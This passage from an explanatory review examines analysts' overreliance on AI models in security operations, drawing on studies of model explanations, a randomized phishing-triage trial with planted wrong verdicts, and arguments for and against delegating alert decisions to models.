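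That plan works only if analysts discover their errors. An analyst who runs a faulty search soon notices, but one who wrongly closes an alert may never find out and so can't learn from the mistake. Rastogi and colleagues recorded what interviewees said they wanted but did not test whether the interviewees could tell good explanations from bad ones. Most of the methods they discuss explain older kinds of AI, for instance by highlighting the words in a log entry that caused an alert. Interviewees also saw some examples written by a GPT model.

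The interviews are more informative about what makes an explanation usable. People who sort incoming alerts wanted a short reason and a next step, while those who investigate complex attacks wanted more detail. Several asked for context from their own organization, such as the log data or past incidents behind a confidence of 92%. The researchers used such remarks to draw a curve in which trust rises with some explanation and falls with too much, though more trust is an improvement only if the output is reliable.

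*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a rule-based scanner finds vulnerabilities and a language model only explains them. In a first study, 20 people judged whether reported flaws were real, using GPT-4's explanations and an ordinary scanner's messages in turn. They rated GPT-4's explanations as clearer (4.45 out of 6, against 3.45), and 13 of the 20 preferred them. But they were no better at recognizing real flaws with GPT-4's explanations. Those who started with these judged 52% of the findings correctly with them and 56% with the scanner's messages. For the other group, the figures were 30% and 24%.

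This first version also followed a fixed outline, which sometimes led the model to explain a false positive as though it were a real vulnerability. The explanation would have given developers reasons to believe the scanner's mistaken report.

The researchers then rebuilt the system so that the model had to look at the project's code and the scanner's rule before answering. The new version also linked each explanation to the path the data took through the program. In a second experiment, 24 people used both versions. The odds that they proposed a correct fix were 2.6 times higher with the new version. If half the fixes were correct with the old version, for example, about 72% would be correct with the new one. Trust and judgments about whether a finding was real did not measurably improve. Participants said they relied on their own reading of the code and valued the links because they led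 to the right place quickly. They wanted the tool to find and explain problems but leave them to judge the findings and apply the fixes.

Explanations therefore seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes earlier research in which explanations sometimes increased overreliance, but reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to a line of code makes checking easier, but a fluent paragraph may only make the answer sound right. In the *From Text to Trust* experiments, people used an AI model to predict strangers' incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime, tasks that gave them little to check an explanation against. Adding a language model's analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the first model's predictions.

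The wording of an answer can also influence trust. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025) had 58 people look for phishing emails or network intrusions with a language model's help. With that help, people raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions, but the model's tone and how definite it sounded affected how much they trusted it. The models in the threat intelligence tests were about as confident in false claims as in true ones, so a confident tone is a poor reason to believe an answer.

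### An experiment with planted errors

The most direct way to measure overreliance is to insert wrong answers and count how many of them people catch. Such experiments with security staff are rare. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how different signals of trustworthiness affect analysts' decisions.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) is an important exception. Bono works for Microsoft and was testing a Microsoft product, an AI agent that classifies emails reported as suspicious. In the experiment, 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 real emails. Of these, 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email with a short justification, and 52 worked without AI. The rest got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved.

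The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. In each queue, one malicious email carried the verdict "not malicious" and one harmless email carried the verdict "malicious", both with plausible reasons. The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email.

| Emails in each queue | Wrong with the agent's verdict | Wrong without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 malicious, correct verdict | 12% | 18% |
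| 19 harmless, correct verdict | 14% | 35% |
| 1 malicious, planted "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |
| 1 harmless, planted "malicious" | 54% | 48% |

Analysts who saw the wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the attack almost three times as often as those who worked alone. For the planted false alarm, the difference was small enough to be chance. About half of the analysts misjudged the false-alarm emails without any AI, so the agent can't have caused most of the errors on them. Without the comparison group, the 54% error rate for the false alarm would have looked like worse overreliance than the 46% for the missed attack.

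The agent still reduced total errors from about eight per queue to about four, based on multiplying the error rates by the number of emails. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Analysts missed on average about 0.9 of the five malicious emails with or without the agent, because its help on four of them roughly offset the harm from the planted error on the fifth.

Accepting the "not malicious" verdicts was also a reasonable strategy. Bono had told the analysts that 95% of these verdicts were correct, which matched the rate in the queue, so an analyst who accepted all 20 would have been wrong once. The experiment is therefore better evidence that human review is a weak safeguard against rare errors than that the analysts were careless.

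People may be less likely to rely too much on a model when they can test the result. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which 60 developers will repair vulnerable programs with and without a language model. Hidden tests detect false fixes, which pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, two of the 16 repairs made by hand were false fixes, compared with none of the 16 made with the model. The pilot is far too small to favor either method. The researchers expect the full study to find more false fixes with the model, partly because earlier studies found that developers relied too much on models even after explicit warnings.

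### The case for letting models decide more

The main argument for delegation is that people can't keep up. Rastogi and colleagues cite figures that put the average operations center at 3,832 alerts a day, 62% of them ignored. Without a model, nobody would assess those roughly 2,400 alerts. A model that misses 40% of the real attacks among them would still find the other 60%, provided someone has time for the alerts it flags.

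People also make many mistakes. In Bono's experiment, analysts without AI missed more than one in six malicious emails and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. Models and the software around them are improving. The structured workflow that Tsegai and colleagues built missed far fewer attack alerts than common designs using the same model. But they present it as a way to support analysts rather than replace them, and they recommend that people review decisions with serious consequences.

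Microsoft's product already closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts would mostly agree with those verdicts. Analysts working this way found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI, assuming the agent made no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many under more pessimistic assumptions.

The cost formula is less conclusive. If 120 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious, an agent with 80% precision and recall, close to what Microsoft measures internally, flags 120 emails and closes 880. The flagged emails include 96 of the malicious ones, and the closed emails include the other 24. At the speeds and error rates in the experiment, analysts need under six hours to review the flagged emails and confirm about 84 attacks, or one every four minutes. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals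 only if they are minutes.) Reading the other 880 would take about 26 hours and uncover 13 more attacks, or one every two hours.

Analysts should start with the flagged emails. Whether to read the rest depends on what else they could do with 26 hours and how much damage a missed phishing email might cause. A successful one can give an attacker a way into the whole company, so two hours may well be worth spending. Although analysts usually agree with the agent, they would still catch 54% of the attacks it missed by reading the remaining emails.

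### The case against

The first objection, raised by Nath and colleagues, is that supervising a model takes experience, which analysts have traditionally gained from the routine work that models are now taking over. The practitioners in their study widely expect entry-level work to shrink, though few expect operations centers to run without people. This is a forecast, and none of these studies measured whether security staff lose skills. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on other office work in which people who got fluent help from a model felt a strong sense of understanding but learned the least. If the same is true of security work, the recruit who believed the incident-report tool could help train newcomers may have been wrong.

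Checking is also tiring and dull. Someone who reviews a model's verdicts all day sees mostly correct ones, so checking gradually seems less necessary. There is little evidence of this among security staff. Reddit users mention the burden of correcting models, but their posts don't measure fatigue, and Bono's analysts worked for less than an hour on average. Their 46% miss rate comes from a single session and could be higher after months of uneventful checking.

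The third objection is that delegating work to a model can leave nobody clearly responsible. If a model closes an alert and a break-in follows, the analyst who never saw the alert, the manager who approved the system and the company that sold it can each blame the others. One Reddit user described an organization whose security chief was unsure what risks generative AI posed and whose chief risk officer didn't know how to classify them. Responsibility may also affect how well people check a model's output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), how much people over-rely on automated output seems to vary with the task, the interface and their accountability.

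Short experiments can measure how much time language models save security staff, and companies that sell the tools have reason to run such experiments. But lost skill and fatigue would take months or years to show up, and nobody has yet followed a security team long enough to find out whether they occur.

### Working rules that the evidence supports

Teams should first give models tasks that a person can check much faster than do. Practitioners already use models this way for scripts and searches, and the research on explanations suggests that easy checking also protects against overreliance. A team can make more tasks suitable by speeding up checks, for example by requiring a link to the log entry or line of code behind each claim. The experiment with 24 developers supports such links for repairing flaws, but not yet for deciding which findings are real.

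A reviewer who is meant to catch the model's errors should judge each case before seeing the model's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces overreliance, and Bono's analysts caught 83% of the planted attacks without the agent's verdict but only 54% with it. For the 880 closed emails in the example, independent review would find 20 missed attacks instead of 13, but it would take 35 hours instead of 26 and raise about 300 false alarms instead of 120. A team that can't do this for every case can do it for a random sample.

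Teams can also plant known errors in their own queues, as Bono did, and count how many their staff catch. Some colleagues should judge the same cases without the model, so that the team can tell errors missed through overreliance from errors missed because the case was hard. The test needs more than 20 planted errors, because with so few, a measured catch rate of 54% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

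None of these studies supports a single accuracy threshold above which a model may act alone. An agent that is right 95% of the time may be good enough to close complaints about spam but far too unreliable to dismiss signs of a break-in.
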